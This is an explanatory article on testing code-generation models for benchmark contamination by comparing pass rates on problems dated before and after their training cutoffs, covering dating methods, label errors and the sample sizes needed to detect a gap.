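# Comparing code-generation performance on code from before and after a model's training cutoff

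## What contamination is and why researchers compare old and new code

Large language models learn to write code from huge collections of text and programs, much of it from public websites. The problems that researchers use to test those models often appear on the same websites, next to their solutions. A model may therefore have trained on some of the test problems, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. One way to look for this is to take problems with known publication dates and compare the model's success rate on those published before its training cutoff (the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains little or nothing) with its success rate on those published after. In principle, only the earlier problems could have been in the training data.

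The best-known early example dates from March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tried the model on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021, solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil's newsletter article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported this result and added a test that divided the problems more precisely by date. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but failed every one from after 12 September.

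Luck is a very unlikely explanation for GPT-4 solving all ten older problems and none of the ten newer ones. Suppose GPT-4 was equally good at both sets and solved ten of the twenty problems. There are 184,756 ways to pick which ten, and only one of them puts all ten among the older problems. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small tables, also counts the opposite outcome, in which all ten are among the newer problems. This gives a p-value of 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

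A p-value this small does not establish the cause, because it could also result from Codeforces making its easy problems harder. The September test makes that explanation less likely, since contest problems are unlikely to change much in a week, but the article does not give the number of problems tested. AI Snake Oil also found that GPT-4, given only the title of a Codeforces problem, produced a link to the contest it came from, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so the link must have come from training. This is good evidence that pages about these problems were in the training data, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 passed the tests by recalling solutions. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up with a regression over thousands of Codeforces problems.

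These results are now old, and recent work does not report such a sharp drop. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of contest problems in which some of the information starts out hidden, compares scores by problem date for six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The scores change gradually, with no sudden drop. However, a sudden drop would be hard to see in this comparison, because it plots the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, which spreads the drop over several years of the curve.

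### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items, their solutions or close copies of either. Memorisation occurs when a model reproduces specific training items or relies on them instead of working out an answer. Roberts and colleagues make the same distinction but define memorisation more narrowly, requiring that someone be able to extract exact or near-exact copies of training examples from the model.

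Some researchers define "contamination" more broadly. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) includes any procedure that means a test is no longer unseen, such as routinely choosing between versions of a model by their scores on that test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also includes answers that a model finds during the test, as when a coding agent reads the fix for a bug in the project's version history. Choosing models by test score and finding answers during the test can both inflate a score, but they fall outside the narrower definition because they don't add anything to the training data.

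### Pass rate and pass@k

Researchers usually score generated code by running it against tests. The pass rate is then the share of problems for which the code passes every test, but some studies use the term for the share of a problem's tests that the code passes. Roberts and colleagues do so because a Codeforces problem can have more than 500 tests, and an all-or-nothing score discards most of that detail. A program that passes 400 of 500 tests scores 0.8 on their measure and 0 on the stricter one, so a gap in one kind of pass rate is not comparable to a gap in the other.

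Models also give different answers on different attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes all tests. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. For each problem, generate n solutions, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

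pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k solutions that contain no correct one.

Suppose a model generates ten solutions to a problem and three pass. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues showed that calculating the estimate directly from the observed success rate is biased downwards. Here, that rate is 0.3, and the calculation 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 0.83.

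The choice of k strongly affects the score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from the same paper, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The choice of k also affects the measured gap between older and newer problems. If a model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each older problem and a 20% chance of solving each newer one, the gap is 10 percentage points at k = 1, about 16 at k = 5 and about 1 at k = 20.

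### Why outsiders use dates

The obvious way to check for contamination is to search the training data, but outsiders can rarely do this. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers of frontier models do not release their training data, though some release the models themselves.

Many developers search their training data for test items, mostly by matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each test item and looked for any of them in the training data. AI Snake Oil called this method brittle because a copy with different names and numbers would go undetected. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, still uses text matching. It looks for any run of eight consecutive units of text that a training document shares with a test item. It reports matches in at most 0.026%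 of the documents in any data source, which is reassuring only if copies tend to be literal.

Textual similarity is often a poor guide to whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Matton and colleagues note that renaming a variable leaves a program's meaning unchanged, while changing one keyword can alter it completely. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems until a text-matching filter no longer flagged them. They then trained CodeLlama 13B, a small open model, on the rewritten versions. Its pass@1 on the original problems rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4.

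That was deliberate, and it leaves open how often reworded copies get into training data by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked this in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, using a language model to judge whether items had the same underlying task as a test problem. They found at least one copy for 76% of their Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Their definition of a copy is broad, since a training item counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which almost any large collection of Python probably contains. But a text-matching filter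 like OpenAI's would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces copies and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Using a date avoids both obstacles, because it requires neither access to the training data nor a rule about how similar is too similar. Roberts and colleagues describe the cutoff as a natural experiment. Nobody has to train one model with the test items and another without them, because the cutoff already separates items the model may have seen in training from those it should not have seen. This separation is imperfect, since developers' stated cutoffs can be vague or missing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, lists cutoffs as late as June 2026 but found none for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

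### What goes into the gap

Call the pass rate on the older half minus the pass rate on the newer half the gap, in percentage points. To see what it can reveal, split each pass rate into what the model would have scored with no exposure to any test item and what exposure added. Let s_old and s_new be the shares of the older and newer halves that were in the training data, and let b be the average gain in pass rate, in points, on an item that was. Exposure then adds b × s_old to the older half and b × s_new to the newer half. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

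gap = b × (s_old − s_new) + d,

where d is the difference there would have been with no exposure at all. Much of d is drift, meaning change over time in the difficulty or style of the code.

Suppose 60% of the older half and 5% of the newer half were in the training data, and exposure raises a model's score on the code it has seen by 10 points. If the two halves are equally difficult, d is zero and the gap is 10 × (0.6 − 0.05), or 5.5 points. If the newer code is easier by 5.5 points, d is −5.5 and the gap is zero, even though exposure has raised the model's score on the older half by 6 points. If the newer code is harder by 5.5 points, a model that had seen none of the code would still show a gap of 5.5. A study by date measures only the gap, which depends on four unknowns (the share of each half in the training data, the effect of exposure, and d).

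The effect of exposure on scores, b, can be small even where exposure is certain, which is the main reason to keep the two apart. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new SQL and Python tasks, each offering four values to choose from and no way to work out which was right. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies task by task. Knowing the answer raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language, from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The copies had seen each answer record 32 times. The size of the effect depends partly on how strongly Singh applied the fine-tuning, so the figures do not transfer to contest problems, where a model can also reason its way to a solution.

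Researchers also can't assume that s_new is zero, because new projects reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tests three models for memorisation of 580 code repositories created in the last three months of 2023, after the models' reported cutoffs or very close to them. It reports strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of the repositories, although its counts, 68 to 82 depending on the model, come to slightly less. A test with a 5% threshold would flag up to 29 repositories by chance, but subtracting those still leaves several per cent.

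The hardest term to estimate is d. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, studied it in forecasting, where models predict the outcomes of real events. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes in either half. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, apparently because models know more about the world close to their cutoff. This cause probably matters less for contest problems, which depend less on current events, though it may matter more for code that uses fast-changing libraries. Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores and dates alone cannot separate memorisation from other effects of time, however many questions a study has. This result applies to pass@1 too, so similar scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a test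 is free of contamination. Estimating d requires outside information, such as a second model that saw neither half, or an assumption that ability without memorisation changes smoothly over time, in which case a sudden jump at the cutoff points to memorisation.

The value of d can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write questions from mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. If turning the papers into questions left the models nothing to recall, as the researchers argue, then b was close to zero and d accounted for almost all of the difference.

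The identity also assumes that b is the same for both halves and that exposure to an item helps only with that item. Spiesberger and colleagues have evidence against the second assumption. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of the MBPP problems. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on that half and by 7.2 points on the half whose copies they held back. The standard errors are above 3 points, and some of the gain may be ordinary learning, since the model's HumanEval score also rose. But if the two halves had been older and newer code, the training would have raised both pass rates by at least 7 points and added only 1.5 points to the gap.

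## How code is labelled seen or unseen

Researchers split test code into older and newer groups by comparing each item's date with the model's training cutoff date. Both dates are less certain than they seem, and even when both are correct, they don't establish whether the item was in the training data.

### Dating the model

Most studies start from the developer's stated cutoff, but some developers state two. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they can be months apart for other models. The same page gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. A split by date needs to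 use the later date, because code from April 2025 could be in Haiku 4.5's training data even if the model knows little else about that month.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) collects Linux kernel bugs and splits them at 31 January 2025, which it takes as the published knowledge cutoff of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But according to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 trained on data up to July 2025, so its training data could include six months of bug fixes that the study treats as unseen.

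Stated cutoffs can also be coarse or inconsistent. Anthropic gives only a month, so Huang and colleagues had to choose a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a day, 30 April 2026, but calls it only a "knowledge cutoff". *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports two stated dates for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, one in March 2024 and the other in August.

Some researchers use the release date instead. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, drew their newer half from code repositories created after 31 March 2025 and accepted any model with a cutoff or release date before then. This is safe for the newer half if the model's weights are public, because the released weights don't change. It is less safe for a model available only through the developer's servers, because the developer may update it. The release date works poorly as a boundary for the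 older half. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, so splitting at release would label more than four months of unseen code as seen. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their older half from a dataset published in 2019.

Later stages of training complicate all of these dates. After training a model on a very large body of text and code, developers adjust its behaviour in post-training, often with more recent material. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its September 2021 cutoff. Current models go through more post-training. Anthropic's (2026) summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes "substantial post-training" and lists data sources that include text generated by other models and material from users' feedback and bug reports. A single cutoff date also gives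 little indication of how much of the training data comes from the last few months before it.

### Estimating a cutoff from the model's behaviour

Models often give the wrong date when asked for their training cutoff, so asking them is unreliable when the developer hasn't stated one. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 gave a date about a year before its stated cutoff of November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, nearly three years too early.

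A better method is to test the model itself. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted the text of each version. It defines a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions the model predicted best. For models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset, this was March 2020, which matches the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama models it was 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that training data were older versions, many of them from general web crawls.

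This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which many commercial developers do not provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. They then used an algorithm to find the event dates at which the average score dropped. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 for events up to November 2024, when its score began to fall, in line with its stated cutoff. Among models with no stated cutoff, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a single drop in July 2024, while GLM-4.5 had one in March 2024 and another in January 2025.

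For eleven models from nine developers, the earlier of two drops falls in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops went through separate training phases, but it would be odd for nine companies to end a phase in the same month. The cause may instead be a change in the news questions or in the web pages that all of these companies collect.

A more basic problem with using such estimates to split code is that the score drops when the model stops knowing most of the news, while a clean newer half has to start after the last training data, which may be much later. For most of the models with a stated cutoff, the last drop comes before that cutoff. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop is in September 2023 and the stated cutoff is July 2024, so relying on the estimate would put ten months of possibly seen code in the newer half. Cheng and colleagues showed that cutoffs can differ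 between kinds of text within one model, so news and code may have different cutoffs too, but neither study tested code. A cautious researcher would treat a behavioural estimate as the earliest plausible cutoff, start the newer half at the model's release date, and leave out code written between those dates.

Estimating the cutoff from the test code would be a mistake. If researchers split the code at the date where the pass rate falls most, they will find a gap even in random scores.

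### Dating the code

**Contest problems** have the clearest dates because organisers publish each one on a known day. Roberts and colleagues chose Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, partly because both have released new problems steadily for years. Each site can therefore supply problems from before and after the cutoff. Comparing an old benchmark with a new one would mix the effect of the cutoff with every other difference between the benchmarks.

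The contest date is still a poor guide to when solutions became available. Competitors' solutions on Codeforces become public after the contest, and copies may keep appearing elsewhere for years. A problem from the month before the cutoff may therefore have had few solutions online when the developer collected the training data. Roberts and colleagues also estimated how widely each problem had spread, by counting mentions of its name or number in GitHub repositories that mention Codeforces. This gives each problem a degree of exposure instead of labelling it seen or unseen. But they collected the Codeforces repositories in July 2023, almost two years after the cutoff, so some of the mentions came too late for training.

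**Commit dates** record when a programmer saved a change to a repository. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (Cao, Zhang and Cheung, 2024) used creation times such as these to sort 2.5 million Python functions by year, from 2018 to 2023. A commit date can be much later than the code itself, because moving a file, reformatting it or importing an old project may give a new date to code that has been public for a decade. Grouping by calendar year adds a smaller problem, because a mid-year cutoff splits that year's code.

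**Repository creation dates** are easy to look up, but they don't show when the code inside was written. Rahman and colleagues describe code from repositories created after 31 March 2025 as guaranteed to be unseen. They excluded forks, which GitHub labels as copies, but someone can download an old project and upload it as a new one, or paste a file from an old library into new work. *BenchChecker* found signs of memorisation in new repositories, which suggests that such copying is common. The opposite error is also possible, since code written last week in a ten-year-old repository would count as old.

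**Fix dates** are the natural choice for bugs, because the fix is what the model has to produce. Huang and colleagues dated each kernel bug by the commit that fixed it. Their bugs come from Syzbot, an automated system that looks for ways to crash the kernel and posts what it finds to a public mailing list, so the report is public before the fix, sometimes by months. A bug reported in November 2024 and fixed in March 2025 belongs to the newer half, but a model with a January 2025 cutoff could have trained on the crash report and any early discussion of the cause. The model has very probably also trained on much of the surrounding kernel code.

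**Forum questions** have at least two dates, one for the question and one for the answer, and users can edit both later. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned Stack Overflow questions from January 2021 to December 2025 into 1,000 data-science tasks. It did not split the tasks at a model's cutoff, and a split by question date would be hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote each question and two of them wrote new reference solutions. Only 17.5% of these solutions faithfully reproduce the accepted answer, and about half use a fundamentally different strategy. Memorising the original page would therefore often give a model an answer that differs from the study's reference solution.

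The table shows how six studies handled these choices. *BenchChecker* has no older half because it looks for memorisation directly.

| Study | Date used | Cutoff rule | Items in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horace He | Contest date | Before 2021 or recent, for a September 2021 cutoff | 10 older, 10 newer |
| Roberts and colleagues | Problem's publication date | September 2021, for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Thousands of Codeforces problems in total, from 2010 to 2023 |
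| Cao and colleagues | Creation time, such as commit date | Each model's own cutoff | 384 functions for each year, 2,304 in total; the halves vary by model |
| Rahman and colleagues | Older: inclusion in a 2019 dataset. Newer: repository creation date | 31 March 2025, after each model's cutoff or release | 200 older, 200 newer |
| Huang and colleagues | Date of the commit that fixed the bug | 31 January 2025 | 218 older, 316 newer |
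| *BenchChecker* | Repository creation date | Last three months of 2023, after or very close to the models' cutoffs | 0 older, 580 newer |

The counts for Huang and colleagues are calculated from the percentages they report for a total of 534 bugs. Another option is to use only items newer than every model's cutoff, as *Beyond Passing Tests* did with programming contests. All the models are then tested on the same problems, which none is likely to have seen, but there are no older items for comparing performance before and after the cutoff.

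### Why correct dates can still give wrong labels

Code from before the cutoff may never have reached the training data, because model developers collect only part of what is public and then discard much of it. C4, a web dataset that several of the models in *Dated Data* trained on, filtered out pages containing code, so those models could have learned to program only from other sources. Rahman and colleagues took the older half of their code from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions used to train several well-known code models. The models they tested have therefore probably seen this code, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it.

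Training data probably also includes a smaller share of the code published shortly before the cutoff than of older code. Cheng and colleagues found that a web crawl from 2023 contained many versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016, so material that had been online for years had many more chances to enter the training data. They studied Wikipedia, but code that people copy between projects should follow the same pattern. An older half that covers only the last few months before the cutoff, like the eight months used by Huang and colleagues, is therefore likely to contain a smaller share of seen items than one that goes back a decade. However, a longer window also leaves more time for programming style and libraries to change.

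Code dated after the cutoff can also be a copy of code that was public before it, and such a copy is still seen code. Copies can get into training data even when the original source is excluded. RefinedWeb, another web dataset, excluded everything from Wikipedia's own site, yet Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, copied from other websites. Removing duplicates also missed some copies in the datasets they examined, including ones that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Code is copied in similar ways, through mirrors of whole repositories, libraries bundled inside other projects, and files that differ only in their licence notice.

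Training on another model's output, often called distillation, can also expose a model to a solution. If the first model memorised the solution, it may reproduce it in the second model's training text, perhaps with new variable names, even if the second model's developer removed every copy of the original. Most of this material will date from before the first model's cutoff, so distillation should mainly increase exposure to the older half. It exposes the second model to newer code only if the developer gave the first model recent code to work from.

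A growing share of newer code also comes from language models. Gong and colleagues warn that some recent Stack Overflow answers may be AI-generated, and Cao and colleagues raise a similar concern about programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot. A class that a model wrote in 2026 was not in the training data of a model from 2025, but it may closely resemble what the 2025 model would write, which would make it easier to reproduce. This lowers d, the term in the gap identity for the difference that would exist without any exposure.

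Finally, a yes-or-no label doesn't show which part of an item the model saw. The model could have trained on a contest problem's text but no solution, on a bug report but no fix, or on an earlier version of a function. Roberts and colleagues tested for some kinds of partial exposure by asking models to produce a problem's title from its number, and its topic tags from its title and number. A model that can do so has probably seen a page about the problem, but knowing the title helps little in solving it. Partial exposure of this kind counts towards the share of seen items but adds little to the average benefit, b.

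### What label errors do to the gap

The effect of wrong dates can be worked out from the identity gap = b × (s_old − s_new) + d. Let p be the share of code from before the true cutoff that was in the training data, and q the share of code from after it. Suppose that a fraction f of the older half actually dates from after the cutoff, and a fraction g of the newer half from before it. Then

s_old = (1 − f) × p + f × q,

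s_new = (1 − g) × q + g × p,

and subtracting one from the other gives

s_old − s_new = (1 − f − g) × (p − q).

If fractions f and g of the two halves are mislabelled, the part of the measured gap that comes from exposure is multiplied by 1 − f − g. For example, if a tenth of each half is mislabelled, that part shrinks by a fifth.

The kernel bugs show how large this can be. The newer half covers eleven months, from February to December 2025. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on data up to the end of July, six of those months belong in the older half. Fixes arrived at a fairly steady rate, about 27 a month before the split and 29 a month after it, so g would be roughly 6/11, or 0.55, and about 170 of the 316 newer bugs would have the wrong label. With the earlier illustrative figures (p = 0.6, q = 0.05 and a benefit of 10 points), this would shrink the measured gap from 5.5 points to 2.5. The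 real loss is probably smaller, since fixes from the last months before the cutoff are less likely to be in the training data than earlier ones.

Using a release date as the boundary also narrows the gap, because it raises f. If a study of Claude Fable 5 took its older half from the twelve months before the model's release in June 2026, a little over four of those months would come after the January cutoff. That would make f about 0.36 and reduce the gap from 5.5 points to about 3.5.

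Copies in the newer half reduce the gap by raising q. If 15% of the newer code was in the training data instead of 5%, the gap falls from 5.5 points to 4.5. It could shrink by more than this, because people copy popular code most often, and a model is also most likely to have memorised popular code.

The contribution of drift does not shrink in the same way. If code arrives at a constant rate over a fixed period and gets harder by the same amount each month, the average dates of the code before and after the boundary are half the period apart, wherever the boundary falls. For the nineteen months of kernel bugs, that is nine and a half months. A misplaced boundary would therefore cut the contribution of exposure by more than half but leave that of drift unchanged. The gap would be smaller, and drift, which is unrelated to contamination, would account for a larger share of it.

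Leaving out items dated close to the cutoff removes the most doubtful labels. It also reduces the amount of data and moves the halves further apart in time, which allows more drift between them. The interval ranges from none in Huang and colleagues' study to about six years in Rahman and colleagues' study, counted from the dataset behind the older half to the start of the newer half.

### How long a split lasts

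Which code belongs in the newer half depends on the model's training cutoff. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for all four of its current models, and Anthropic has since listed the same month for Claude Fable 5.2. In early December 2026, there is therefore just over five months of code newer than these models' cutoff, compared with seven months for GPT-6 Astra.

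Every newer half in the table predates these models' training cutoffs. The latest kernel bugs date from December 2025, six months before the Claude cutoffs and four months before GPT-6 Astra's. Huang and colleagues planned for this by building a system that collects newly discovered bugs every week. At the 2025 rate of 29 fixes a month, it would have about 150 bugs from after June 2026, less than half as many as the original newer half.

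The time between a model's cutoff and its release, when unseen code can be written, may also be getting shorter. Fable 5 came out more than four months after the end of its cutoff month, and Fable 5.1 only two. Two months are enough for several programming contests, but few new repositories can meet the usual quality rules in that time. Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 commits and 10 stars (GitHub users' marks of approval), and a new project may need many months to reach those numbers.

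Researchers can wait for more code to appear, but by then the model may no longer be current. They can also test an earlier model that is still available. Fable 5 has a January 2026 cutoff, which leaves ten months of newer code, and Anthropic does not plan to retire it before June 2027. Testing it alongside Fable 5.1 also helps separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, because code from February to June 2026 postdates Fable 5's cutoff but not Fable 5.1's. If that code is harder than earlier code, both models should do worse on it. If exposure matters, Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 should be larger than usual on it.

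## How large a gap a sample can detect

A model that is equally good at old and new code will still score differently on two sets of problems, because one set will happen to contain more problems it can solve. These differences shrink as the sets grow, so a study with more problems can detect a smaller gap.

### The standard error of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. It treats the problems in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of similar problems. Suppose the model would solve a share p of that population, and each problem counts as a pass or a fail. The pass rate on a sample of n problems then has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from p) of

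SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The two halves contain different problems, so their errors are independent and the squares of their standard errors add up:

SE of the gap = √(p_old(1 − p_old) / n_old + p_new(1 − p_new) / n_new).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero.

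For example, a model might solve 110 of 200 older problems and 100 of 200 newer ones. The gap is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from −4.8 to 14.8. This result is compatible with no gap and with a gap almost three times the observed one.

When two models attempt the same problems, researchers can reduce noise with a paired comparison, which compares the models' results on each problem and so cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens an unpaired comparison to comparing one model's score on this year's exam with another's on last year's, which may have been easier. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. A split by date is always unpaired because no problem can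 be in both halves.

Pairing does help when comparing the gaps of two models, such as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Wang found that, on many benchmarks, the problem-by-problem difference between two models of similar ability has a variance of about p(1 − p), the same as one model's results, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two. The difference between their gaps therefore has about the same standard error as either gap alone, and any drift that affects both models equally cancels.

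### The sample size for 80% power

Power is the probability that a study will find a true gap of a given size statistically significant. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of significance half the time, so the power is only 50%. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, because a normally distributed estimate falls further than that below its true value only 20% of the time. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 2.8 standard errors. With n problems in each half and a pass rate of about p in both, this gives

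n per half = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / gap²,

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared and the gap is a proportion, so 10 points is 0.10.

| True gap | Problems per half, 50% pass rate | Problems per half, 20% or 80% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 63 |
| 10 points | 392 | 251 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 1,004 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 6,272 |

Most of the studies described so far could detect only large gaps. At a pass rate of 50%, the smallest detectable gap is 14 points with the 200 items per half that Rahman and colleagues used, and 12 points with the 218 older and 316 newer kernel bugs that Huang and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues sampled 384 functions from each year. Their margin is ±5 points for a single year's pass rate and ±7 for the difference between two years, and the smallest detectable gap is 10. With Horace He's ten problems per half, the smallest detectable gap is about 63 points,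 so only a collapse like GPT-4's would have shown up.

Designs that compare each item with a version of itself can detect much smaller gaps. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions and on reworded copies. Using the same multiple of 2.8, they calculated smallest detectable effects of 3.4 to 5.0 points on four benchmarks with 3,691 items in total. At a 50% pass rate, a split by date would need between 1,568 and about 3,400 problems in each half to detect effects of that size.

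### When only some items were seen

Without drift, the gap is the benefit of exposure multiplied by the difference between the two halves' shares of seen problems, so it is usually smaller than the benefit. If exposure adds 10 points and the model has seen every older problem and no newer one, the gap is 10 points, and 392 problems per half are enough to detect it. If the shares differ by only 50 percentage points, the expected gap falls to 5 points and the required sample quadruples to 1,568 problems per half.

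Detecting the 5.5-point gap from the earlier illustration takes about 1,300 problems per half, or about 2,000 if a tenth of each half is mislabelled.

In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) derive the same rule for a broader class of tests, which look for signs of exposure in a model's answers or in the probabilities it assigns to text. If the model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark, the average signal is proportional to α, so the number of items needed grows as 1/α². They also prove that a better test cannot avoid this scaling when the signal is weak, though it can start from a stronger signal. If exposure doesn't affect the model's behaviour, these tests cannot detect it with a sample of any size.

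Shihab and colleagues also found that planning formulas of this kind can fail at small sample sizes. They tried the sizes that their own formula recommended for nine tests, and all nine failed because its normal approximation was poor for samples that small. The approximation is safer with hundreds of problems per half. For a study with a few dozen, it is better to simulate the whole experiment many times and count how often the gap is significant. The Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can calculate power by either method.

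### Why the smaller half limits precision

Newer problems are usually scarcer than older ones, and adding older problems does little to make up for this. The standard error of the gap depends on 1/n_old + 1/n_new, and the smaller group contributes most of that sum.

To check for memorisation, Gong and colleagues compared DSEffi-Bench tasks from before and after June 2024, using that one date for every model. This gave 904 older tasks and only 96 newer ones, which is about as precise as 174 in each group. GPT-5.4 solved 67.6% of the older tasks and 60.4% of the newer ones, a gap of 7.2 points with an interval of about ±10. Doubling the number of older tasks would leave the interval at ±10, while doubling the newer ones would reduce it to about ±7.6. At a 50% pass rate, the smallest detectable gap is 15 points, and even an unlimited number of older tasks would only reduce it to 14.

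Across all 16 models, the pass rate was on average 3.5 points lower on the newer tasks. Averaging over 16 models only partly makes up for the small sample, because they all attempted the same 96 newer tasks. If those tasks happen to be hard, every model's score falls. With Wang's correlation of 0.5 between models, the average gap of 16 models is about as precise as that of two uncorrelated ones, and its interval is about ±7 points. The correlation is probably lower here, because the models' pass rates range from 17% to 67%, but even a correlation of 0.3 would give about ±6 points. The average gap is therefore not statistically significant, and Gong and colleagues reasonably call the comparison a "sensitivity check".

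The results vary widely, from a gap of 14.7 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to −4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the sixteen gaps, only those for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-Next (13.3 points) are significant when tested alone. But sixteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if no model had a gap. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which Chandrahas's library offers, requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.003. Qwen3-Coder-Next's p-value is too high, at about 0.01. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's is borderline, between 0.001 and 0.004 depending on how one estimates the standard error.

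Using a single date for all the models also weakens the comparison. Eleven of them came out in late 2025 or 2026 and may well have trained on Stack Overflow posts from after June 2024. Their average gap is 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the five older models. If exposure matters, the newer models should have a smaller gap, but the difference of about 3 points has a standard error of about 2.

Studies of current models face the same shortage. With the estimated 150 or so new kernel bugs mentioned earlier for the latest Claude models, a study could not detect a gap smaller than 11 points at a 50% pass rate, however many older bugs it used.

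### What repeated attempts can and cannot fix

A researcher who runs out of new problems can still reduce noise by having the model attempt each one several times. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same problem, from data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging over K attempts divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged. If the newer half happens to contain unusually hard problems, a hundred attempts at each will give a more precise score on those problems but won't correct for their difficulty.

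Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, so the total variance with K attempts is

1/12 + 1/(6K).

With one attempt per problem, the variance of a problem's score is 1/4, the usual p(1 − p) at a 50% pass rate. Four attempts halve the variance, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For a study with 392 problems per half, the smallest detectable gap falls from 10 points with one attempt per problem to 7.1 with four and 6.3 with ten, and more attempts cannot bring it below 5.8. Attempting four times as many problems once each would take the same computation as four attempts per problem and reduce the smallest detectable gap to 5.0 points.

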